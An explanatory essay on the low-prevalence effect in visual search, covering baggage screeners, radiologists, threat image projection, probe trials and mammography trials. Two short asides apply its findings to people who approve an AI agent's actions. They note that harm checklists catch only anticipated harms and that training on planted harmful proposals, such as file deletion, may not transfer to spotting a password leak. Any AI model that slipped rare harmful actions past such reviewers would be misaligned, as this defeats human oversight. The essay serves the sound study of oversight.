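Searching for several kinds of target at once is harder than searching for one, even when all of them are equally common. X-ray machines colour a bag's contents by material, so an explosive tends to look orange and a steel knife blue or black, and a screener looking for both can't search for one colour alone. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, describe an experiment in which Menneer and colleagues asked people to search X-ray images for two categories. People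 were less accurate when they searched for both together than in separate searches, though the loss was smaller when the categories shared important features. Godwin and colleagues found that the loss can grow when one target is rarer than the other.

### Thirty items that hardly ever appear

Laboratory experiments seldom include enough very rare targets to measure how often people miss them. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by analysing data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players act as airport screeners. According to *Repeated exposure to task-relevant and task-irrelevant information*, simulated X-ray images of bags move along a conveyor belt, and players tap any prohibited item they see. They can swipe a bag along the belt to earn bonus points for speed, and they receive feedback after every bag.

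The game's developer, Kedlin, supplied anonymous records from December 2012 to March 2013. Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013), which reprints Duke University's announcement, gives the number of searches as 20 million, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* gives it as about 200 million. Half of the bags contained one of 78 kinds of prohibited item. The game set how often each kind appeared, and Mitroff and Biggs compared that frequency with the share that players caught.

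Players caught 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 rarest kinds, each of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The detection rate rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, which accounted for about 92% of the variation between items. On such a curve, a drop in frequency from 3% to 2% lowers the detection rate by the same amount as a drop from 0.15% to 0.10%, because the ratio is the same. The curve is therefore fairly flat for common items and steep for rare ones.

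Stephen Mitroff argued that low overall vigilance could not be the cause, because half of the searches contained a target, so players had no reason to get into the habit of passing every bag. He thought they gave the rarest items low priority because so many other things were worth looking for.

This weakness would barely show in a player's overall score. If each bag held at most one target, the 30 rarest kinds together would appear in no more than 45 of every 1,000 bags. Missing 73% of them would mean at most 33 misses among 500 targets, which adds less than 7 percentage points to the overall miss rate. Mitroff and Biggs see the same danger in mammography, where about 0.5% of cases contain a cancer but fewer than 0.05% show architectural distortion, a sign of cancer in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape.

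Mitroff, Biggs and colleagues argue in *What can 1 billion trials tell us about visual search?* that games make it possible to study questions that had been out of reach, and the ultra-rare items are a good example. Mitroff also told the Association for Psychological Science that his group had replicated the effect several times. But nobody assigned frequencies to items at random, as an experimenter would have. If the game's designers also made the rare items harder to recognise, that explains some of the gap. Players also had less practice with the rare items, earned points for speed and got feedback after every bag, which tends to make people stricter about reporting a target.

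Mitroff and Biggs had not tested professional screeners, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *It's Relatively Easy to Spot Water Bottles in Airport Scanners*, so the 27% is a poor estimate of how often a professional would find a rare weapon.

### Adding common targets to a rare-target search

If people miss rare targets because they hardly ever answer "present", giving them other, more common targets to find should help. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested this in 2007 as one of seven attempted remedies. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013) reports that, in Wolfe's design, one kind of target appeared on 34% of trials, a second on 10%, a third on 5% and a fourth on 1%, while half the trials had no target. People still missed the rare kinds more often than the common ones, though Wolfe's group did not run a statistical test on the difference.

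An experiment in the 2005 tool-search study had already shown the same pattern. When people searched for a mix of targets that appeared on 44%, 10% and 1% of trials, they missed 11% of the most common kind, 25% of the next and 52% of the rarest. The 52% miss rate is well above the 30% for tools at 1% prevalence with nothing else to find. The two experiments may not be comparable, but the common targets did not keep people from missing the rare ones.

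The 2005 team also tested whether people missed rare targets because they had too little practice with them. At 1% prevalence, people saw 40 targets over 4,000 trials and missed 41% of them. At 34% prevalence, they saw 34 targets in the first 100 trials and missed 11%. Since the number of targets was almost the same, lack of practice is unlikely to explain the whole effect, in the laboratory or in Airport Scanner.

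Continuous monitoring gives similar results. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* compares two ways of making a target rare. Lowering the rate of all targets raised misses by 7.2 and 8.2 percentage points in two experiments. Making one kind relatively rare while other targets stayed common produced gaps of 12.1 and 7.6 points in two further experiments. The displays differed between experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that adding common targets may worsen the effect of rarity.

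### Radiologists and the serious lesion

Nakashima and colleagues found an exception. They asked 10 radiologists and 10 novices to look for three kinds of lesion in lung scans. The most common was a bulla, an air pocket that is usually harmless. The next was a ground-glass nodule, which can be an early cancer, and the rarest was an obvious cancer. Each person saw 2,000 images for up to one second each, and half the images contained one lesion. Participants pressed a different key for each kind, or another key if they saw none. They weren't told how common each kind was.

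| Lesion | Share of images | Missed by novices | Missed by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulla | 40% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Ground-glass nodule | 8% | 8.7% | 1.7% |
| Cancer | 2% | 11.5% | 1.5% |

Radiologists missed the most common lesion more often than the two rarer ones. The rarer the lesion, the more often the novices missed it, but the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate low-prevalence effect, because it had 10 novices who each saw 40 cancers, and the standard error on the cancer figure was 5.3 points.

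Nakashima and colleagues suggest that having to name the lesion protected both groups, because they could not routinely press a single "present" or "absent" key. They think radiologists also did better on the rare lesions because they knew how serious these were. Radiologists often leave a single bulla out of their reports, so some may have seen it and answered "absent" out of habit.

The task was also unusually easy. A bulla looked like a black circle, a nodule like a grey one and a cancer like a white one, and all were clearly larger than the blood vessels around them. Novices' false-alarm rate fell from 9.0% in the first of the four sessions to 2.0% in the last, while their miss rate stayed at 5% to 7%. Nakashima and colleagues infer that the novices were learning what a healthy lung looks like. The result still shows that the rarest kind of target is not always the one people miss most,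 at least when experts know it matters and can recognise it at a glance.

### Paying more for the rare target

Knowing that a rare target matters does not help everyone find it. Nakashima and colleagues note that novices in earlier work by Rich and colleagues often missed rare targets even after reading that finding them was very important. Hadjipanayi and colleagues tried payment instead.

Four online experiments each had 36 participants, who memorised three household objects, such as a kettle or a helmet, and then looked for any of them among eight objects arranged in a circle. Half of the displays contained one of the three. In the first experiment, one target accounted for 70% of these appearances, another for 20% and the third for 10%. People missed the rarest target most often and took longest to find it. In the second experiment, the three targets were equally common but worth one,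 two or seven points, which bought tickets in a lottery for £25. People earned points only if they answered correctly within a second, and they missed fewer of the more valuable targets.

In the third experiment, the rarest target was worth seven points and the most common was worth one, so the expected payoff from each was the same (10% × 7 and 70% × 1). If people had searched according to expected payoff, they should have missed the two about equally often. They still missed the rarest target most and the most common one least.

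The fourth experiment kept the same prevalences and time limit but awarded two points for every target. The low-prevalence effect was larger than in the third experiment, so that experiment's higher reward for rare targets seems to have reduced the effect without removing it. The difference between experiments was statistically reliable for response times, but for misses one of the two reported tests was significant (p = 0.02) and the other was not (p = 0.13). Different people took part in each experiment, and Hadjipanayi and colleagues describe the comparison as exploratory.

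Larger or better-designed rewards might do more. Hadjipanayi and colleagues describe experiments by Navalpakkam and colleagues in which people searched for a single kind of target. Participants lost more points for a miss than for a false alarm, and gained more for a hit than for correctly answering "absent". This scoring restored detection of rare targets, but two other groups got contradictory results. A few extra lottery tickets are a weak incentive compared with keeping a bomb off an aircraft, but a screener on an ordinary shift has no bomb to find and so never gets the reward for finding one.

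### Why common kinds crowd out rare ones

A person looking for something keeps a description of it in mind, which psychologists call an attentional template. The template steers attention towards objects with matching features, such as colour or outline. When someone searches for several kinds of target, the templates compete, and those that recently led to a find, or that the person expects to need, get more weight. A baggage screener who mostly finds bottles will look at bottle-shaped things first and may pass a bag before looking at an odd tangle of wires.

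Hadjipanayi and colleagues suggest that people may set these weights by probability matching, dividing their effort in proportion to how often they expect each kind of target. In Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 mixture, a person who did this would give 68% of their effort to the most common kind and 2% to the rarest, which is a poor division if the rarest kind is guns.

Repetition might be a simpler explanation, because common targets repeat more often and people respond faster to a target they have just seen. Hadjipanayi and colleagues tested this in their fourth experiment. People got faster when the common target appeared several times in a row, but they still found it faster than the rarer targets when it followed a different kind of trial.

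The weights also appear to change slowly. According to a guide from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, how often a target has appeared over the long term influences searchers more than recent trials or predictions of what is coming. A briefing that one kind of threat is more likely today may therefore have little effect on an experienced screener. Practice with planted targets also seems to be specific to the kind of target, since Becker and colleagues found that their probe trials mainly helped people find the kind that the probes contained.

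Dividing the work is one way around the competition. Menneer and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets when different observers looked for different kinds than when each observer looked for all of them. Dividing the work requires more people, or more passes over the same image.

Attention does not account for everything, since people in Hout and colleagues' experiments looked straight at some rare targets without reporting them.

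### Incidental findings

A radiologist checking a chest X-ray for pneumonia may correctly report that there is none but overlook a lung cancer in the same image. Radiologists call the cancer an incidental finding, meaning something potentially important that was not the main reason for the scan. One review found incidental findings in 24% of a mixed collection of cases, although many turn out to be harmless.

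Trafton Drew, Melissa Vo and Wolfe inserted a picture of a gorilla into lung scans, and 20 of the 24 radiologists who examined the scans did not report it. But radiologists are not looking for gorillas, whereas they do know that a patient with suspected pneumonia may have cancer.

In *How did I miss that?*, Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017) tested a search task in which people knew about every kind of target. Twelve people memorised three specific pictures, such as a particular rabbit, and three broad categories, such as furniture, then searched displays of 4 to 16 photographs for any of them. The specific pictures stood for a suspected illness and the categories for incidental findings. When the two kinds of target were equally common, people missed 9% of the specific targets and 27% of the categorical ones. In a second experiment, with 12 other people, only 20% of the targets were categorical,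 and these appeared in 10% of displays. People missed 5% of the specific targets and 37.5% of the categorical ones.

Wolfe and colleagues had expected this because of how people decide when to stop searching. Categorical targets take longer to find than specific ones, but people seem to stop based partly on how quickly they find the specific ones. In the first experiment, participants answered "absent" slightly sooner in the mixed condition than when all six targets were categories, although the categorical targets took about as long to find in both. This small difference may not be enough to explain so many misses, and competition between templates could also contribute.

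Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020), in *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, tried three remedies in the same task. The first was a reminder after every ten searches, in which a red box marked one object and people said whether it was a target. People missed only 2% of the marked categorical targets and raised no false alarms, but they missed as many as before in the ordinary searches. They could remember the categories and recognise a marked example, so the misses arose during the search itself.

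Asking people to answer twice, once about the specific targets and once about the categories, did not help much either. Only a checklist clearly reduced the misses. On every display, people had to confirm whether each of the six targets was present, which took much longer. An approver could use a similar checklist of harms for each proposed action, but it would cover only the kinds of harm that someone had thought to include.

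## Airport screeners and planted test threats

Most people in the search experiments were students or online volunteers who had never inspected bags professionally. Airport screeners are trained for the job, know what a missed bomb could do, and see weapons far less often than participants in any experiment. RTI International, a US research institute that has studied airport officers, reports that screeners found about 2,600 guns in 1.6 billion carry-on bags in 2015, or roughly one in 600,000. That count excludes guns that nobody found, so the true number is higher. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* puts a typical inspection at around six seconds. At that pace, an officer would look at images for about 1,000 hours between guns.

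For each image, the screener clears or rejects the bag, and a colleague usually searches rejected bags by hand. Screeners also reject bags when too many objects overlap for them to be sure nothing is hidden. A false alarm therefore delays a passenger by a few minutes, which is minor compared with letting a weapon onto an aircraft.

### Newly trained officers

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 newly trained US checkpoint officers. The officers looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of X-ray images. In the first three sets, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat, and the officers weren't told whether their answers were right. In the fourth set, half of the bags did, and the officers received feedback. The fifth set was like the first three.

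The officers detected a larger share of the threats in the fourth set than in the sets where threats were rare, so their training had not protected them from the low-prevalence effect. Some of the improvement carried over to the fifth set, where they found more threats than in the first three sets and had a lower criterion.

All the officers saw the sets in the same order, so some of the gain in the fifth set could come from practice. But practice alone would not obviously make people more willing to report a threat, and results from the first three sets give some indication of how much practice helps. It is harder to tell why the fourth set helped, because threats became common and feedback began at the same time. The experiment ended with the fifth set, so it cannot show how long the benefit lasts. A prevalence of 5% is low for a laboratory, but it is about 30,000 times the rate at which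 guns turned up in 2015.

Becker and colleagues list this study among the few in which prevalence affected both sensitivity and the criterion. Most laboratory studies find a change only in the criterion. Whether sensitivity appears to change can depend on how researchers calculate it, a problem that Swiss researchers have examined with experienced screeners.

### Experienced screeners

Buser's (2023) doctoral thesis at the University of Basel, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, describes an experiment with 71 professional screeners who had two years of experience on average. Each took a one-hour test twice, three to five weeks apart. Threats appeared in 12.5% of the images in one session and 50% in the other, and were divided equally among guns, knives and homemade bombs. The screeners knew the prevalence in advance.

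Experience did not remove the effect either. When threats were rarer, the screeners caught a smaller share of them, raised fewer false alarms and decided faster. False alarms changed more consistently than hits. By a common measure of effect size, prevalence accounted for 63% of the relevant variation in false alarms and 36% of that in hits.

Knowing the prevalence was not enough for the screeners to set their criterion. They were still adjusting during the first 20 minutes. Over the next 20, they became more willing to report a threat in the 50% session and less willing in the 12.5% session, and after that their criterion held steady. Buser concludes that people have to experience a prevalence before they fully adapt to it. This adjustment can be mistaken for a vigilance decrement.

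Sensitivity, measured as d′, was higher in the session with fewer threats. Taken literally, the screeners had become better at telling threats from harmless bags while spending less time on each. Buser finds this implausible and blames the assumption behind d′ that the two bell curves are equally wide. Some weapons are obvious on an X-ray and others are nearly invisible, so the impressions that threats give may vary more than those from harmless bags. An alternative measure, called d-sub-a, allows for this:

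dₐ = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the spread of the harmless curve divided by the spread of the threat curve. When s = 1, the formula reduces to d′. Buser's data gave an s of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.89).

Suppose a screener catches 85% of threats and rejects 10% of harmless bags when threats are common, but catches 70% and rejects 2% when they are rare. The screener's d′ rises from 2.3 to 2.6, as if they had become better at telling threats from harmless bags, while dₐ with s = 0.65 stays at 2.2.

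However, the argument is partly circular. Buser estimated s from how hits and false alarms changed between the two sessions, assuming that only the criterion had changed. Sensitivity calculated with that s is almost bound to come out equal in both sessions, so the experiment cannot rule out a small real change in sensitivity. The result is more believable because other researchers, including Wolfe's group and one led by Yanik Sterchi, have found values of s near 0.6 for X-ray images.

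By this measure, rarity has little or no effect on professional screeners' ability to detect threats, but it still makes them miss more threats. The American and Swiss studies differ in their measures, in how rare the threats were, and in the officers' experience, so comparing them cannot isolate any one cause. The gap in prevalence probably matters, since Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in the criterion where the gap was wider. They found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Professionals may still start from a better position, since RTI International reports that officers search more slowly and more accurately than untrained people.

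Rarity also affects how screeners respond to machines that sound an alarm for possible explosives. *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from the Swiss research group CASRA, reports that a reliable machine raises detection when screeners do poorly without it. But whether screeners act on an alarm depends on how likely it is to be right. If one bag in a million held a bomb, and the machine caught 90% of bombs but sounded for 5% of harmless bags, only about one alarm in 55,000 would be for a real bomb. CASRA recommends giving screeners clear instructions when fewer than half of the bags that trigger an alarm contain explosives.

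### The 95% failure rate

In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got prohibited items through airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, according to Techdirt's *'Tis The Season To Fail To Catch Contraband And Explosive Devices*. News outlets rounded this to a 95% failure rate, which people now cite as a measure of how often screeners miss things. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates of 95% for baggage screeners and 30% for radiologists. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* suggests that screeners may miss items partly because people tend to overlook a second item after finding the first.

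Chance cannot explain so many failures. If the testers' attempts were a fair sample, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 88% to 99%. But the testers' job was to find weaknesses, so their attempts may not have been typical. They were also testing the whole checkpoint, so a failure was not necessarily a miss at the baggage X-ray. An item hidden under clothing never goes through that machine, and an officer there might correctly flag a bag but a colleague might then miss the item in the hand search.

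The department repeated the exercise in 2017, and a source who knew the classified report told ABC News that "screeners, their equipment or their procedures" had failed more than half the time. When asked whether the rate was 80%, the source said that was in the ballpark. IFSEC Global reports that the department's inspector general made eight recommendations, all classified. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport security, said that it took the findings "very seriously" and was improving screening. Neither the source's account nor the TSA's statement separates officers' errors from equipment or procedural failures.

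Results from other covert tests varied widely. The table combines the 2015 result with figures from Police Magazine (2007) for Los Angeles and Chicago, and from The Points Guy, a travel site, for Minneapolis. The Minneapolis figures come from a local television station's unnamed sources, and the TSA would neither confirm nor deny them.

| Test | Attempts | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2006 | 70 | 75% |
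| Chicago O'Hare, 2006 | 75 | 60% |
| Homeland Security team, 2015 | 70 | 96% |
| Minneapolis, April 2016 | 12 | 75% |
| Minneapolis, a later test | 18 | 94% |

Real bombs were almost nonexistent at all these airports, so differences in prevalence are unlikely to explain the gap between 60% and 96%. The testers' methods, the items they carried and the local staff could all have contributed. According to The Points Guy, the Minneapolis result does not mean officers there would miss a routine threat such as a gun in a carry-on.

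These tests are evidence that checkpoints fail against prepared adversaries, and the low-prevalence effect may be one of several reasons. None of the tests measured that effect, which would require sending the same items past the same officers when such items were common, and counting how many harmless bags the officers rejected.

### How threat image projection works

Airports can check whether screeners are paying attention without relying on undercover testers by using threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener rejects the bag, a message explains that the threat was fictional. If the screener clears it, the system records a miss. The system tracks each screener's hit rate, and those whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

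Buser reports that airports project fictional threats onto about 1% to 4% of images. European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes at the machine at a time, in which a screener who takes six seconds per image would see two to eight of these threats. This rate is still low by laboratory standards, but it is thousands of times higher than the rate of real guns.

Threat image projection could help by showing screeners more threats. They would then expect threats more often, which should lower their criterion for reporting one. Projected threats also provide feedback that the job otherwise lacks, because a screener who clears a bag with a real bomb in it does not find out about the mistake at the time. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* adds that feedback tends to improve motivation, which can improve performance.

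There is less evidence that planted test threats help than their wide use might suggest. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection was better at airports that had adopted the system than at those that had not, and in which screeners said it made the work more engaging. Airports that adopt a system early may differ from others in staffing or training, so this comparison is weaker than a randomised trial. The results of the American programme are classified, so it is hard for outside researchers to learn how often to project threats or which images work best.

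In a video-surveillance experiment by Judith Gelernter of Carnegie Mellon University, 108 people watched footage containing 2, 9 or 25 threats, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon*, a trade-press report. Those who saw only two missed about 45% of them, and most of the missed events were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife. Gelernter suggested that screeners should routinely encounter simulated threats. However, people who saw 25 threats also had more practice at recognising them, which may explain part of the difference in miss rates.

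### What a screener's score measures

Airports also use projected threats to judge their staff. GAO, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, lists them as one of the TSA's three main measures of officers' performance, along with annual proficiency reviews and covert tests. But a score based on a few projected threats is a poor measure of one person's performance. An early study by Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger analysed up to seven months of data and found that scores for cabin baggage were too unreliable to judge individuals, with reliability below 0.58 on a scale where 1 means perfectly repeatable.

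Buser analysed a larger set of data from a European airport and found that a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum, requires about 100 projected threats per screener. If threats are projected onto 1% to 4% of images, a screener has to view 2,500 to 10,000 images to see 100 threats, which takes roughly 4 to 17 hours at the machine. Even with 100 threats, a screener who truly catches 80% would often score between 72% and 88%.

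A repeatable score may still not measure how well a screener finds real threats. Buser cites work by Robin Riz à Porta and colleagues, who found that a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. A screener could score well by learning to spot the flaws in pasted images, such as a gun that lies impossibly across a suitcase's frame, without being good at finding real guns. Buser compared scores on projected threats with the results of covert tests, in which people carried physical threats through the checkpoint, and concluded that the scores can be a valid measure of real detection.

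Familiarity with the stored images also affects scores. Fox News (2015) describes leaked results from Orlando showing that many officers missed projected threats one June. The TSA's spokesman called the month an anomaly and blamed new and less experienced officers, scheduling changes and threat images that the staff had not seen before. If unfamiliar images can lower scores that much, high scores in other months may be partly due to officers having seen the same weapons before.

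### Bursts of common targets

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested a laboratory version of this remedy. People looked for guns and knives in X-ray images, with few threats and no feedback. Partway through, they did a short run in which half the bags contained a threat. After each answer in this run, the image stayed on screen with any threat circled in red, along with praise or a notice that the person had missed it. The run improved detection but also increased false alarms. Its weapons were different examples from the ones in the main task, so people were not just memorising particular images.

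The 2013 study followed the same plan with real officers. But a burst takes the officer away from real bags for several minutes. Becker and colleagues asked whether single targets scattered through the work, much like projected threats, would work as well. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among offset Ls. Each student did one block of 250 displays, with a target in 10% and no feedback, and another block that added 50 displays with feedback. For half the students, the extra displays came as a burst in the middle of the block, and half of those displays contained a target. For the other students, the extra displays appeared at random points and all contained a target, and Becker and colleagues call these probe trials.

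Both methods raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays, with no reliable difference between them. Students given scattered probe trials saw a target in 25% of all displays, compared with about 17% for those given the burst, so the probe method may have benefited slightly from having more targets. Scattered probes also let a supervisor track a person's performance and see when they need a break.

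### Probes mostly help with the probed kind

People in that experiment knew exactly what to look for, and the probes contained it, but an airport cannot plant every possible bomb. In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O, each present in 10% of ordinary displays, and Becker and colleagues varied how many of the 50 probes contained each letter.

| Share of the probes that contained this letter | Gain in hit rate for this letter (standard deviations of individual gains) |
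|---|---|
| None | −0.16 (no reliable change) |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

Students who saw probes of only one letter became much better at finding it and no better at finding the other. If the probes had made students search more thoroughly, they should have become better at finding both. The probes also reduced the share of displays containing the unprobed letter from 10% to 7.5%.

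A third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 students. Four-fifths of the probes contained one letter and the rest contained the other. Hits rose from 68.0% without probes to 75.6% with them, mostly because students less often missed a target by never looking at it. Such misses fell from 17.8% to 12.5% of displays with a target, while the share of targets that students looked at but failed to recognise did not change reliably. Students inspected about 17 of the 24 letters before giving up on a display with no target, whether or not they had seen probes.

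The probes changed the order in which students looked at the letters. Over roughly the first 12 fixations on a display with no target, students favoured letters that resembled the frequently probed target, such as Qs if the probes had mostly been Os. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by steering attention towards the features of the probed target. In terms of Wolfe and Van Wert's model, the probes led students to inspect certain objects earlier, but not to inspect more objects before ending the search.

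However, in the other three experiments, students took longer to answer "absent" with probes, which suggests that they searched longer. Becker and colleagues do not rule out a higher quitting threshold. They note that students may have tried harder to avoid misses because an eye tracker was recording them, and that the larger displays made small timing differences harder to detect.

The fourth experiment, with 81 students, tested whether probes help only if people know which displays were probes. Half received feedback on the probes, and for the others the probes looked like any other display. Across both groups, hits on the frequently probed letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and the benefit did not reliably depend on feedback. Becker and colleagues infer that probes help because people notice more targets of a given kind and come to expect them.

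They still recommend feedback, since people miss about 30% of unannounced probes, and a probe they don't notice cannot change their expectations. The group with feedback also did better overall, at 75.1% against 68.0%. But that advantage also appeared outside the block with probes, so part of it may be a chance difference between the groups.

These findings are for letters with no features in common. Weapons vary far more, and Becker and colleagues think it may be impractical to plant enough examples to cover them all. They leave open the possibility that varied probes of guns, knives and bombs could prime a general idea of "weapon" and help screeners find kinds that were never planted. The same doubt would apply to planting harmful proposals for people who approve an AI agent's actions, since practice on commands that delete files might do little to help them notice a message that leaks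 a password.

### The price in false alarms and time

Becker and colleagues found no rise in false alarms in any of their experiments, and at first interpreted this as a gain in sensitivity. But false alarms stayed below about 2%, because a T is easy to tell from an L on inspection. That was too few to calculate d′ or the criterion, and they acknowledge that harder images might give a different result. False alarms did rise with Wolfe's X-ray images, which were harder.

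When threats are as rare as guns in hand luggage, a small shift in the criterion can add many false alarms for each extra threat found. If the criterion of a screener with a d′ of 2 falls from 1.5 to 1, the hit rate rises from 31% to 50% and the false-alarm rate from 0.6% to 2.3%. If one bag in 600,000 contains a gun, this means about 50,000 extra hand searches for each extra gun found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the searches turn up and how many people they deter from carrying a gun, but any airport would also have to consider the longer queues.

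Inserting test targets also takes time. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, students took 2.99 seconds to answer "absent" in the blocks with extra displays and 2.76 seconds in the others, an increase of about 8% on nearly every search. The 50 extra displays, each followed by a three-second message, lengthened the whole block by roughly another third. Threat image projection avoids most of the time added by extra displays because it uses bags that the officer has to inspect anyway. Inserted cases are not always worth the effort. In a simulated breast-screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found them no better than having two people check each image.

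Training on harmless objects may avoid the difficulty of choosing which threats to plant. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* describes four experiments in which novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted items, then searched simulated bags for threats. The idea is that someone who can quickly dismiss a hairdryer or a shoe will notice whatever does not fit. The novices became better at telling bags with threats from harmless ones, an improvement that planted threats have not clearly produced with X-ray images.

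## Breast-cancer screening

Radiologists who read screening mammograms examine breast X-rays from women without symptoms and decide who should come back for further tests. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the number of cancers at three or four per 1,000 women screened in North America. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) gives 8.6 per 1,000 for the United Kingdom, where women are screened every three years instead of every year, so more tumours have time to appear between visits. A British reader has to examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, which would include about 43 cancers.

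False alarms and missed cancers both harm women. At each round of screening, 3.3% of British women and 9.3% of American women have further tests although they have no cancer. Missed cancers are often found only when a woman develops symptoms before her next appointment. Doctors call cancers found this way interval cancers, and there are about 2.9 per 1,000 women screened in the UK. Some of them grew after the mammogram, so not all were missed.

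Readers learn about false alarms sooner than about misses. Tests soon show whether a recalled woman has cancer, but a missed cancer may take years to appear. English centres review interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, every month, but the images can be old by then. If the laboratory findings on feedback apply to readers, this delay would tend to make them require more evidence before recalling a woman.

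### A laboratory study and a clinical one

In *Prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* (2003), David Gur and colleagues tested whether prevalence affects radiologists' accuracy. The radiologists rated chest X-rays, not mammograms, for several kinds of abnormality. The researchers planned to compare prevalences from about 33% down to about 2%, according to Grantome, a database of research grants. Prevalence did not significantly change the radiologists' accuracy.

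Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists during their ordinary work at a hospital in Boston. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms with fictitious names and records into the normal workflow, 50 with cancer and 50 without. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Fourteen radiologists took part, and each planted case was read by only one of them. They had agreed to join the study, but none reported noticing anything unusual about a planted case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours, knowing it was an experiment.

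| | In the clinic | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with cancer | about 1% | 50% |
| Readers | 14, one for each case | 6, each reading every case |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity (d′), from these rates | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Criterion (c), from these rates | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible to people with the same training. The results were similar when Evans and colleagues compared only the six radiologists who had read in both settings.

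The design is weak because the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Recalling a case in the laboratory had no consequences for a patient, which could have made the readers more willing to recall. Evans and colleagues think motivation cannot explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. But a radiologist who tries harder may still recall fewer women, to spare them needless tests.

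The problem would have been hard to avoid. Radiologists would have noticed at once if even 10% of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would have required each radiologist to read thousands of healthy cases.

The 30% is also imprecise, because it comes from 50 readings and has a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* cites estimates that 20% to 30% of cancers are missed in real screening, and suggests that low prevalence might cause perhaps half of these misses. That suggestion attributes the whole difference between the clinic and the laboratory to prevalence. The planted cancers were also fairly subtle, and some came from mammograms that an earlier reader had passed as normal.

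### How a measure of accuracy can hide the misses

Gur and colleagues measured accuracy with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Readers rate how confident they are that each image is abnormal, and the curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off on that scale. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

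The area under the curve covers every cut-off, so it does not depend on the one a reader uses. A reader with a sensitivity of 1.8, about the figure for Evans and colleagues' laboratory session, has an area of 0.90 whether they miss 12% of cancers and flag 27% of healthy women or miss 30% and flag 10%. Even a large low-prevalence effect would leave the area unchanged if it came entirely from a change in the reader's cut-off.

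In 2008, Gur and colleagues reanalysed their 2003 data and found that the confidence ratings had changed with prevalence. Evans and colleagues consider this consistent with a change in the criterion. The two studies therefore conflict less than their main results suggest.

However, a change in the criterion does not fully explain the clinical figures. If sensitivity had stayed at 1.8, we would expect the radiologists to have raised false alarms on about five of the 50 healthy cases in the clinic, but they raised 10. The correction Buser used for airport screeners makes the apparent loss of sensitivity larger. With 50 healthy cases, chance might just explain the gap, but the radiologists may also have examined the images less thoroughly in the clinic. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* likewise interprets the results as showing lower sensitivity when cancers were rare.

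In another laboratory experiment, described in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues gave 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest images but varied how many abnormal ones the radiologists were told to expect. The expectation did not seem to affect how many correct observations they made, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists accurately identify abnormalities, ignore expectations*. But half of the images were abnormal, so anyone who had expected fewer would soon have noticed that there were more. Buser's screeners also needed to experience a prevalence before they fully adjusted to it.

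### Two readers in opposite orders

Screening could also suffer from a vigilance decrement. In England, readers work through batches of 30 to 50 women's mammograms. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, a trial protocol, describes the work as skilled and pressurised but often intellectually unchallenging. Two people read each batch, normally in the same order, so if both tire, the women at the end get two tired readers.

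In the CO-OPS trial, software randomly assigned the two readers of each batch to read it in the same order or in opposite orders, so that each would be fresh for different women. The trial ran for a year at each of 46 English centres, with 360 readers, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the results for 1,194,147 women.

| | Opposite orders | Same order | Difference (95% confidence interval), percentage points |
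|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 0.88% | 0.87% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
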